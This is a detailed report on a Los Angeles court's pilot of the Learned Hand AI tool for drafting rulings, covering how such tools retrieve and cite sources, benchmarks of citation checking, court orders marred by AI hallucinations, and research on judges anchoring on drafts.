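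None of this explains why the Los Angeles contract is priced at $314,000 when Riverside is testing the company's product for $10,000. Los Angeles had a strong negotiating position, because a young company gains a lot from naming the country's largest trial court as a customer. Klapper's Stanford biography names the court as a customer in its first paragraph. The court could have asked for a nominal price, or for a later discount if its judges' feedback improved the product. No published account of the contract mentions either request.

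## Turning a case file into a draft order

Learned Hand appears to have published no technical account of how its product works. Most of what outsiders know comes from the company's press releases and interviews, and from software directories. Legaltech Hub's entry gives the fullest list of steps but reports no tests of the features it describes. Users have confirmed a few points. One such user is Samantha Jessner, the Los Angeles judge who chairs the technology committee and is testing the tool. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reports that she uses it as a research aide and that AI helps her draft rulings.

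### From upload to export

A judge or research attorney uploads the papers, or the software syncs them from the court's case management system, the database that holds its filings. Syncing saves time and makes it less likely that someone forgets an exhibit. It is unclear whether Los Angeles has connected the tool to its own system, but the court says testing happens apart from live cases, which suggests it hasn't.

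The software then needs the papers as text, but lawyers often file exhibits as scanned images, which a computer can't search until character-recognition software converts them. A faint photocopy or a handwritten note may come out garbled, and every later step uses the converted text.

Next, according to Legaltech Hub, the platform extracts the relevant facts, identifies the disputed issues and organizes each side's arguments. Some of this work is tedious for people. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who uses AI to prepare for hearings, told Wu that his clerks would spend 30 minutes to an hour on a chronology that software produces immediately.

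The analysis follows the procedural standard for the type of motion and the court. For instance, evidence against the complaint is mostly irrelevant on a demurrer, but judges decide summary judgment motions based on the evidence. A summary written for one type of motion would mislead a judge deciding the other, and a general chatbot may not produce the right kind unless the judge specifies it.

The software also does legal research and checks the citations in the lawyers' filings and in its own output. It then produces a first draft of a research memo, a proposed order or an analysis of the issues. The user can select a statement to see its source, ask follow-up questions, and edit the draft on the platform or export it to Word. It is unclear whether the source links still work in Word, or whether the tool ever checks the sentences a judge adds there.

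### How a passage becomes a cited sentence

Learned Hand hasn't explained how its software finds the right page among thousands. Legal software usually uses retrieval. *What the Scores Miss* (2026), a paper on AI retrieval in legal work, notes that LexisNexis and Westlaw have built it into their services.

A program first cuts each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and labels each one with its document and page. A small language model then converts every passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The model is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so "The floor was wet" and "someone had spilled water" get similar lists, although a keyword search for one would miss the other.

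To find material on a question, the software converts the question into a list of numbers in the same way and compares it with the list for every passage. One common method multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the developer has scaled all the lists to the same overall magnitude, a higher total means a closer match. The software gives the best matches, say the top 20, to the model that will write the draft, with instructions to use only those passages and to put a label after each sentence.

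The model still writes one word fragment at a time, but with the right passage in its input, an accurate sentence becomes much more likely than an invented one. Ordinary code then turns each label into a link.

The link therefore leads to the passage the model cited, which may not support the sentence. Two runs on the same file can also produce different drafts, because the software picks among probable fragments of text. A judge who sees only one draft can't tell how different another would have been.

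Some current models accept more than a thousand pages at once, so a developer can skip the selection and give the model the whole case file. This avoids leaving out a relevant page during selection, but the model can still miss a detail in a very long input. Learned Hand may use either method or both.

### The closed library

In Learned Hand's August 2025 press release, Klapper called the platform "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and court-specific guidance. This should keep out invented cases, blog posts, outdated legal summaries and other people's AI errors.

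"Closed" describes the sources the software looks up. The models' training text, much of it from the internet, still affects every sentence they produce. The software also has to use the parties' filings, which advocates wrote. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation in which legal research products hallucinated, though they too drew on databases of real law. The products' makers told Wu that the tools have improved significantly since.

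A library's contents can also be skewed toward one side. Judge Braswell, quoted by Thomson Reuters, says that if someone asks for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case, the answer may rely more on articles from the defense side because larger firms publish more. A library with practice guides and commentary might have this problem, which one limited to statutes and decisions would avoid. Learned Hand doesn't appear to have published a list of its library's contents.

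### Models from three companies

Learned Hand says it assigns each step to a particular model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This makes sense because one model may be better at finding facts in a long record and another at writing legal prose. The company can also replace either model when a better one comes out, and a second company's model may catch an error that the first would miss in its own work. But models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two lawyers who read the file separately.

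Thomson Reuters (2026), in describing a benchmark for legal AI, warns that when work is split into steps, an error in one step carries forward and the result may still look coherent. A draft can therefore fail fairly often even if each step usually goes right. Suppose, for illustration, that a draft takes five steps, that each goes right 95% of the time independently of the others, and that no later step repairs an earlier one. All five steps then go right 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. A well-designed system would have some repairs built in.

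### Ready-made prompts

The company says judges don't have to write prompts, the instructions a chatbot user types in. The software supplies its own for each type of motion, so a judge who is bad at prompting should get as good a first draft as one who is skilled at it. It should also apply the same questions to both sides' papers.

Rodriguez's method shows why that could help. He told Wu that in a hypothetical age discrimination case he would upload everything and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. This is a good way to find the plaintiff's best evidence, but a judge would also need to ask for evidence that supports the employer.

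Jessner does write prompts. She told Wu that she may ask the tool for the controlling authorities in California on some subject, and that she can ask it "pretty specific questions." So only the standard workflow can be free of prompts, and the wording matters again once a judge starts asking follow-up questions.

Ready-made prompts also give the judge less control. Braswell guards against slanted answers by telling her AI tools to gather contrary views. A judge who accepts Learned Hand's standard draft has to hope that the company included a similar instruction. The company doesn't seem to have published its prompts, so the lawyers in a case can't check.

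### The judge's own style

Accounts differ on what the tool does with samples of a judge's earlier writing. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reported that it can use them "to help reach conclusions and even draft tentative rulings." KFI AM 640, retelling the story, said the samples help structure arguments and draft rulings. The Times' version is more worrying because reaching a conclusion goes beyond style. But its wording may just be loose, and there is no other public evidence that the samples are meant to affect outcomes.

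Writing samples from a judge could affect outcomes by accident. The simplest way to imitate a judge is to put several old rulings into the model's input and ask it to match their style. A developer can also train the model further on those rulings. Learned Hand hasn't said which method it uses, but in both cases the samples contain results as well as phrasing. If four of five sample rulings grant summary judgment, the next draft may be more likely to grant it too. A court could test for this by running the same motion twice, once with samples that mostly grant such motions and once with samples that mostly deny them.

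Judges reuse a good deal of text, especially the paragraphs that set out the legal test, so a draft that includes the judge's usual version of those paragraphs needs less editing. The judge may also read it less carefully because it already sounds right.

### An invented case: water in aisle 7

The law in this example is real, but the case, documents and drafts are invented. Dana Ortiz slips on water in a supermarket, breaks a wrist and sues the store for negligence. The store moves for summary judgment, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the water.

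Under section 437c of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge grants a motion for summary judgment if "all the papers submitted show that there is no triable issue" of material fact and the moving party is entitled to judgment under the law. A fact is material if it could change the result of the motion. An issue is triable if the evidence would allow a reasonable jury to find for the party opposing the motion. The Santa Barbara County Superior Court explained in one ruling that the judge decides whether issues of fact exist, not who is right, and that any doubts count in favor of the opposing party. Plaintiff Magazine's *Eight tips to keep your case in the ring* notes that even one triable issue of material fact defeats the motion.

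To hold the store liable, Ortiz has to show that it knew about the water, or that the water had been there long enough for a careful store to find it. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that a jury may infer that a spill was there long enough if the store didn't inspect the area within a reasonable time. The time of the last inspection could therefore decide this motion.

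The store's list of undisputed facts is called a separate statement. The California Rules of Court's *Chapter 11 · Law and Motion* requires the store to cite the exhibit, title, page and line of the evidence for each fact. Ortiz files a response, with her own evidence for each fact she disputes. In a tentative ruling, Traber (2025), a Los Angeles judge, quoted an appellate court's explanation that this exchange gives the parties notice of the material facts and lets the court focus on whether those facts are truly undisputed. Three of the entries in Ortiz's case look like this.

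| Store's fact | Store's evidence | Ortiz's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employee inspected aisle 7 at 2:10 p.m., 15 minutes before the fall, and found it dry. | Manager's declaration, Exhibit A (cleaning log), page 3, line 12 | Disputed. Stock clerk's deposition, page 58, lines 3–17: the clerk last walked the aisle at about 1:00 p.m. and filled in the 2:10 entry after the fall, at the manager's request. |
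| 2. Nobody told the store about the water before Ortiz fell at 2:25 p.m. | Manager's declaration, page 2, lines 8–10 | Undisputed |
| 3. Ortiz does not know how long the water had been there. | Ortiz's deposition, page 41, lines 6–11 | Undisputed |

A good draft would focus on fact 1. It would compare the log with the clerk's testimony, link to both, and explain that jurors who believed the clerk could find that nobody had inspected the aisle for 85 minutes. From that they could infer that the store should have found the water. The draft would recommend denying the motion even though the parties agree on the other two facts, and it would take no position on whether the clerk is telling the truth.

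A bad draft might read: "The store inspected the aisle 15 minutes before the fall. No one had reported water, and plaintiff does not know how long it was there. Plaintiff has raised no triable issue, and the court grants the motion." The citations for the first two sentences would all be genuine, including the one to the log's 2:10 entry.

Another bad draft could mention the clerk and still get the law wrong by calling the log more reliable because it was made at the time. Whether the log was made at the time is disputed, and a jury has to decide that.

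Or suppose the store attaches security camera pictures to its reply, the last paper before the hearing. Section 437c doesn't allow new evidence in a reply, so the draft shouldn't rely on the pictures. A general summary of all the papers could easily include them. Instructions written for summary judgment ought to prevent that mistake, which is probably the best argument for a tool that handles each type of motion separately.

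### How the clerk's testimony gets lost

Losing the clerk's testimony is enough to produce the bad draft, even without an invented case or a false quotation. The testimony can be lost at several points between the case file and the draft.

Retrieval can leave out important evidence. Suppose the software searches for the time of the last inspection, and each embedding has two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands. The question is (0.8, 0.6), the cleaning log is (0.6, 0.8) and the manager's declaration is (0.96, 0.28). The log scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the declaration scores about 0.94. The clerk's key answer, "I put that in afterwards, he asked me to," mentions neither an aisle nor an inspection. Its embedding is (0, 1), so it scores only 0.6. If the software keeps the top two passages, the model that writes the draft never receives the clerk's answer. A real system keeps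 more passages, but it also searches far more of them.

The separate statement should prevent this, because Ortiz marked fact 1 as disputed and cited the page and lines. Software that starts from her response can go directly to page 58. But lawyers sometimes make mistakes in these statements. If Ortiz's lawyer had discussed the clerk in the brief but left the response to fact 1 blank, a program that compares the two lists would treat the fact as undisputed.

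Section 437c, as quoted in Trellis' *Rosas v County*, lets a judge grant the motion because of a defect like that in the separate statement, but doesn't require it. In *Parkview Villas v. State Farm* (2005), a trial judge granted summary judgment after the opposing party filed an inadequate statement. The Court of Appeal reversed because the rest of the opposition had made the factual disputes and the evidence clear. A later appellate opinion on FindLaw repeats the general rule that the reviewing court considers all the evidence the parties offered, except what the trial court properly excluded. So a draft has to take account of the declarations and transcripts even when the lists seem to settle the matter, and it should flag the defect for the judge instead of silently resolving it.

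Summarizing can also lose the testimony. A first summary of several hundred pages might include the line "The log shows a 2:10 inspection, which plaintiff questions." A later step could shorten that to "The store inspected the aisle at 2:10." If the drafting model receives only the shorter version, it can't recover the clerk's testimony, even if it is told to be careful. It isn't public whether Learned Hand's drafting step works from the original papers, summaries or both.

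Klapper says the product flags lawyers who bend the truth, according to Ambrogi's notes on their interview. The store's lawyer arguably did that here by listing fact 1 as undisputed after the clerk's deposition. But to flag this, the software would have to compare the store's claim with the testimony that has gone missing.

A citation check wouldn't necessarily help. The company's Deep Verify feature compares each sentence of a generated order with the sources it cites, and the factual sentences in the bad draft match their sources. A judge who clicked the links would open the log, see the 2:10 entry and find the draft accurate. Christopher Patterson, a Florida chief judge whose court is testing AI tools, told Wu that a judge can take a draft and "plus it up" with relevant facts, which is faster than starting from scratch. But the judge in Ortiz's case would first have to know that the clerk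 had testified. Asking the tool what evidence Ortiz offers against fact 1 might bring up page 58, if the software searches the original papers again and not its own summary.

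## Checking the draft for errors

Learned Hand's main safeguard against a faulty draft is Deep Verify, which checks it sentence by sentence. According to Legaltech Hub, when the draft or a party's filing cites a case, the software confirms that the case exists, that the page reference is right and that the holding (what the court decided) supports the sentence.

Deep Verify has no published test results. The closest public evidence is *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study that tested general-purpose models on much the same task.

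### How well AI catches bad citations

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by older language models about what a case had decided, and checked each on Westlaw. They then gave several models access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and had them look for the errors in 390 of these excerpts. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the most errors. Claude Code, a ready-made agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, raised the fewest false alarms.

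| Type of error | Share GPT-5 caught | Share Claude Code caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation has changed words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, because software can look up each citation and compare the names. The ones in this test were easier to catch than most because the researchers' citations named series of law reports that don't exist, while chatbots usually imitate citations to real series. But a realistic fake also fails the lookup if the database is complete, so Deep Verify should catch nearly all invented cases. A person with Westlaw can do the same in about a minute per citation.

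To check a page number, the software needs a copy of the opinion with the official page numbers. Free databases often lack them, which explains much of the poor result in the table. Deep Verify could do far better if Learned Hand's library includes them. A wrong page number is usually the least harmful error, because the passage is still in the case.

Citing a real case that doesn't support the claim is more dangerous than citing an invented one. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools often make this error. Asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity, for example, a tool might describe a split among the state's courts and cite a case that doesn't mention one. To catch the error, software has to compare the meaning of the sentence with that of the opinion. GPT-5 missed about one such error in six, and Claude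 Code missed one in three.

Some of these errors would also get past a judge who only glances at the source. The legal research site LLRX reports that Lexis+ AI once described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. A judge who clicked that link would see *Arturo D.* discussed but would have to read on to learn that the rule no longer applied.

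False alarms are also a problem. About three in five of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained no error, as did about one in four of those Claude Code flagged. Some of these were real citations missing from CourtListener. A real order should contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. A judge who has dismissed many false alarms may check later warnings less carefully.

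Newer models have come out since, and Learned Hand may have tuned its check to California law, so the table doesn't show how Deep Verify itself would score.

### Misread evidence and missing arguments

The Princeton test covered only citations to cases, but a ruling also depends on the evidence in the file. Deep Verify could catch a sentence that contradicts the page it cites. If a draft in the supermarket case said the stock clerk had inspected the aisle at 2:10 and linked to the deposition in which the clerk denied it, comparing the two should expose the mistake.

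The comparison is less useful when the source is wrong or incomplete. Suppose a handwritten cleaning log says 1:10 and the character-recognition software reads it as 2:10. The draft will say 2:10, and a check against the same converted text will pass it. A person looking at the scanned page might see the error at once. Or a witness may say yes on page 30 of a deposition and take it back on page 90. If the draft reports only the first answer, a link to page 30 will support it, and only someone who has read the rest of the deposition will know that it is misleading.

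Omissions are harder still to catch, because every sentence in the draft can match its source, as in the supermarket case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure" and argues that evaluators should also consider the authority a system leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to evidence, trying to show readers what a summary omitted as well as what it got wrong. Public descriptions of Deep Verify mention finding incorrect statements but not omissions.

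Software could find some omissions by listing every argument in the briefs and every disputed fact, then checking that the draft addresses each one. Learned Hand already organizes the parties' arguments, so it may do something like this, but the company hasn't said so. The list would still omit any case that both sides missed, so someone has to research the question from scratch to find it, as research attorneys do now.

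People also leave things out. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research tools using a survey of state unemployment insurance laws that US Department of Labor attorneys spend six months compiling each year. The attorneys had missed programs or laws in five states that help unemployed people start a business, and Stanford's own research software, STARA, found them.

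### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Afane and colleagues asked three tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about those laws. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored about 50%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 laws that, according to the government's survey, did not exist, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of those that did. STARA scored 83%, or 92% after the researchers allowed for laws the attorneys had missed.

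The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. The researchers concentrated on correcting STARA's apparent errors, so Westlaw and Lexis may also have lost points for answers that were right. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, which forced the researchers to cut the background they gave it.

Liu and colleagues measured how often ordinary chatbots invent cases. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users. The requests were modeled on real filings that had contained fake citations. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. The share that were fake fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are a poor guide to Learned Hand's, because it gives its models a library of real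 decisions. But they suggest that a newer model isn't automatically safer, which matters because Learned Hand can change models at any time.

The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that Ho and Martin cited are for software from 2024. They come from *Hallucination‐Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), which found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The researchers suspected that Westlaw's tool made more errors partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024). Both companies have since released new products.

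The new products haven't ended the problem. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Individual cases like these don't show how often the tools make errors.

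*From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI measure different tasks and appear slowly while the products change quickly. None of the studies above tested draft rulings on motions, and none included Learned Hand.

### Faulty orders from the courts themselves

In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors in them, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. An intern for Neals, the New Jersey judge, had used ChatGPT against the judge's policy. The other judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information about the case. Wingate's chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but this one went onto the public docket before any of that review.

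Among other errors, the two rulings misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed made-up quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Several of these errors concern the case record, so a tool that only looks up cases would not catch them. Checking each sentence against the case file before the rulings went out might have caught them.

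Wingate's case had a further consequence on October 22, 2026, when a federal appeals court threw out his injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's orders had cited invented parties and quotations and a case that doesn't exist.

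Nobody knows how often courts make such mistakes. The federal courts' administrative office has said it doesn't systematically track incidents involving AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

Two California trial courts have adopted invented cases that came from the parties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes the first, a dispute over visits with a divorced couple's dog. The ex-wife cited a fake case from a pet blogger's article on Reddit. The ex-husband, Torres, lost, and the court told his lawyer to write up the ruling. The lawyer included the fake case and a second one, and a commissioner acting as judge approved the order. The Court of Appeal agreed that relying on invented cases was an error, but it let the order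 stand because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it without objecting.

The ex-wife's lawyer later cited the fake case on appeal, explaining that it had seemed reliable because it was already in the court's record. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. An AI draft that repeated a fake citation from a party's brief could also make it look legitimate, and a judge's signature would make it look even more reliable.

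In the second case, a Fresno County judge refused a protective order for a boy whose mother accused his father of abuse. The father's lawyer had cited a case that doesn't exist, and the mother's lawyer said so in writing. The judge still copied the passage containing the citation into the ruling, including a missing space. Three justices of the California Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) and sent the case to a new judge. The opinion doesn't mention AI, but Charlotin's database lists the case with AI use as "implied" and names both the lawyer and the judge.

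Checking the parties' filings may be the most useful thing Deep Verify does, and it could have helped in both cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts run similar checks when filings arrive, or before. But the Fresno judge ignored a clear warning from a lawyer, and could have ignored one from software too.

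The Fresno ruling also contained a subtler error. It said that under the state's Family Code, abuse must put a person in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. The statute contains almost those words, but as one of four definitions, any of which is enough. A program that looked for a matching passage might therefore approve the sentence, although a person who read the whole section would see the mistake.

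### Charlotin's count

*Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026, gives the latest total from Charlotin's database as 2,203 court matters worldwide involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total at the end of 2025 was 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The October total includes 939 matters from before 2026, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of those after the end of 2025. The October total is probably too low for the same reason.

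Mihalovich and Johnson reported the most recent count for California, nearly 90, in May. The worldwide total was 1,545 on June 4, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so California's share was just under 6%. If that share has stayed the same, the state would now have almost 130.

Most of the people responsible are not judges or their staff. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US entries. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The other 20 or so included experts and prosecutors as well as judges.

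The database lists decisions in which a court discussed AI mistakes, including some that ended with only a warning. It doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without any error or how many errors went unnoticed. Some of the growth may come from judges looking harder. Even so, more fake citations are reaching judges than a year ago, which strengthens the case for automatically checking what the parties file.

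### The odds in an order with 40 citations

Small error rates add up over a long order. Suppose an order makes 40 statements that each rely on a citation, and each statement has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody noticed. That could happen if 6% of the statements in the draft were wrong and the check caught 83% of them, which is how often GPT-5 caught misrepresented cases. If the errors are independent, the chance that the order contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

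| Chance of an unnoticed error in each statement | Chance of at least one in the order |
|---|---|
| 2% | 55% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.25% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

Halving the rate of unnoticed errors from 1% to 0.5% of statements lowers the chance that an order contains at least one to 18%. If the six judges in the pilot each issued one such order a week for 50 weeks, about 99 of the 300 orders would contain an error at the higher rate and about 55 at the lower one. To bring the chance for a single order below 5%, the court would need no more than one unnoticed error in roughly 780 statements.

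Real errors aren't fully independent. If the software gets one important case wrong, it may repeat the mistake in five places, so errors would fall in fewer orders than the table suggests, with more in each. Many would also be harmless, such as a wrong page number in a paragraph that nobody disputes. The arithmetic leaves out omissions, because a missing argument has no citation to check.

### The time that checking takes

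The 2024 Stanford study warned that lawyers might have to verify every statement and citation, "undercutting the stated efficiency gains" of the tools, as Legal Dive reported. Checking 40 statements at five minutes each would take 200 minutes, longer than the 119 minutes a California judge spends on an average unlimited civil case from beginning to end.

After the faulty order, Wingate began requiring a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, according to Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025). Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders* adds that final drafts must come with printed copies of all the cases they cite. In Los Angeles, research attorneys would probably do most of this checking.

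Software can reduce the work by clearing citations to sources that plainly exist and match the draft's description of them, leaving a person to read the doubtful ones. An attorney could also focus on the statements that decide the motion, such as the few about the last inspection in the supermarket case. This second approach works only if the draft mentions the dispute.

A research attorney has to read the evidence and the cases to write a memo. With an AI draft, that reading becomes a separate task that a busy person can skip. If checking three 40-citation drafts took the attorney ten hours a week, the tool would have to save 23 to 26 hours a week on other work, more than half of a full-time job, to cover its price at Monterey's pay rates. Without the time spent checking, it would have to save 13 to 16 hours.

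## Keeping the decision with the judge

Even an error-free draft can settle a motion before the judge has thought about it. Suppose a judge reads Learned Hand's draft, which recommends granting summary judgment, before reading the briefs. The judge then reads the briefs to check the draft rather than to decide who should win. Nothing looks plainly wrong, so the judge cuts a paragraph, adds a case and posts the tentative ruling. That satisfies the court's requirement to review and edit every draft. But if the judge would have denied the motion after reading only the briefs, the draft changed the result.

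Whether the judge reads the draft before or after the filings matters most in close cases, where a competent lawyer could write a respectable ruling either way. A good draft could also save a tired judge from a mistake, so its influence isn't always harmful.

KFI AM 640 quotes two critics on this point. Nathan Hochman, the district attorney, said that when an assistant or law clerk proposes a result before the judge has taken a position, it "greatly influences what the judge's position should be." The anonymous judge thinks the influence may last even if a judge rejects the draft, because "psychologically that has become your reference point."

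### Research attorneys write drafts too

The court replies that research attorneys and law clerks have long given judges such help without replacing the judges' independent role. McCormack, the former Michigan chief justice, argues that every objection to AI drafting applies equally to clerks and staff attorneys, whose drafts American judges have revised and signed for over a century. Hochman's example is a human clerk, so he would presumably agree that the influence isn't new.

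Judges have long relied on clerks' work, but the practice can still do harm. Clerks write bench memos to prepare judges for hearings. In Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments*, a judge describes how the clerk writing one frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the authorities. The judge couldn't later reconstruct every small choice that shaped the ruling. Courts accept this hidden influence because they need the help. Whether they should accept it from Learned Hand depends on how the software differs from a research attorney.

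A judge can train an attorney in person. Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, discarded some attorneys' work because he "didn't need a third bad brief," but came to trust others. His last research attorney learned his views and worked as an extension of his approach. A judge can correct Learned Hand's draft or supply writing samples, but it isn't public whether the software applies a correction to the next motion. Judges also learn which mistakes a particular attorney tends to make, which is harder to do with software whose maker can switch models at any time.

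A judge can reject a computer's draft more easily than a colleague's careful memo, because rejecting the draft hurts no one's feelings.

The bigger difference is scale. An attorney who misreads a precedent misleads only the few judges who rely on that attorney, but if Learned Hand misreads it, every judge with a similar motion may get the same mistake. The pilot limits this problem to six judges, a limit that a rollout to the whole Civil Division would remove. Using several companies' models may help less than hoped. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that AI models disagreed with each other much less than humans did on legal tasks, even across different model families, settings and prompts.

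Judges may check a draft less carefully when it is written in their own style, though nobody seems to have tested this. Gilbert (2026), in *'The horror! The horror!'*, printed two paragraphs attacking AI and only afterwards told readers that ChatGPT had written them. He thought the second paragraph had revealed this, because it referred to him by name. A draft ruling is unlikely to contain such an obvious clue.

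McCormack's comparison therefore works fairly well for a single ruling by a judge who treats the draft as a clerk's work. It works less well for a whole court, because Learned Hand could repeat the same mistake in many judges' drafts in the same week, which separate research attorneys wouldn't do.

### Anchoring in sitting judges

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of a first figure or conclusion on a later judgment. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested it on federal magistrate judges, who handle pretrial matters and some civil trials, in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). According to Above the Law, the study included 167 judges and covered five mental illusions, including anchoring.

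The judges read about an injured plaintiff, according to the researchers' description quoted by Buck (2008). A control group only said how much they would award. The other judges first ruled on the defendant's motion to dismiss the case for falling short of $75,000, the minimum for federal courts to hear this type of suit. The researchers explain on The Volokh Conspiracy that the motion was frivolous. But the judges who considered it awarded 29% less than the control group, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*. At that rate, a $1 million award would shrink to about $710,000.

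Later experiments found similar effects. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals adjusted criminal sentences toward random numbers. In one version, they rolled two dice themselves to get the number. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie studied more than 600 trial judges in three countries. The judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages.

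These experiments all used hypothetical cases and measured numbers. They apply most directly to motions about money, such as the attorney fee motions that Riverside suggested to Learned Hand or the fees in a class-action settlement. If a draft proposes a $400,000 fee, a judge who cuts it to $350,000 has exercised independent judgment but may still have started from the wrong figure. On summary judgment, the judge grants or denies the motion instead of setting a figure, and anchoring research offers less evidence about how a proposed answer affects that choice.

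The researchers also chose anchors that carried no useful information. A draft ruling usually carries some, so a judge has good reason to give it weight, which makes it harder to tell sensible reliance from overreliance.

### Following the software's advice

Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount contrary information, is closer to the choice between granting and denying a motion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they liked AI. For a judge, changing a draft's result takes much more effort than approving it with a few edits, because the whole analysis may need rewriting.

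Time pressure makes the problem worse, at least in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts shifted toward an AI system's predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, and shifted more when they had to hurry. More experienced participants relied on the software less. Judges are experienced, but the time study's average of less than 13 minutes per hearing suggests that many are also in a hurry.

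The experiment closest to the Los Angeles pilot used the court's own debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues asked 66 law students to decide whether plaintiffs had met the legal requirements for a default judgment. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI assistant's answer on each requirement, with quotations from the file. On average, the assisted students got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% for those who worked alone, and took 26% less time. The assistant by itself got about 93% right.

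The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted one on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly. The results also varied with the task. When a plaintiff had asked for more in the default request than in the complaint, assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects and unassisted students caught 11. On defects involving the debtor's address, assisted students caught 12 of 19 and unassisted students caught 13.

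This is good evidence for using AI to help with checklists, but deciding a motion for summary judgment is rarely that simple. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's research attorneys spend about four. The assistant's design probably mattered too. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while explanations that helped them check the evidence could make them less likely to. Learned Hand's drafts contain both persuasive prose and links to sources, so it isn't clear from the research which effect would be stronger.

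In the largest experiment with judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. Districts resolved more cases when more of their judges had early access to JudgeGPT and the training specific to it. The estimated gain was 6.3% in a district with the median share of such judges, and the appeal rate didn't rise.

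That is reassuring about speed and, to a lesser extent, quality, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. The researchers' analysis of the chat logs comes closer. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have settled on a conclusion and wanted help writing the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the substance, for example by asking the chatbot for the right decision or for an opinion written with little input from the judge. These judges had to ask specifically for that kind of help, whereas Learned Hand's standard workflow ends in a draft.

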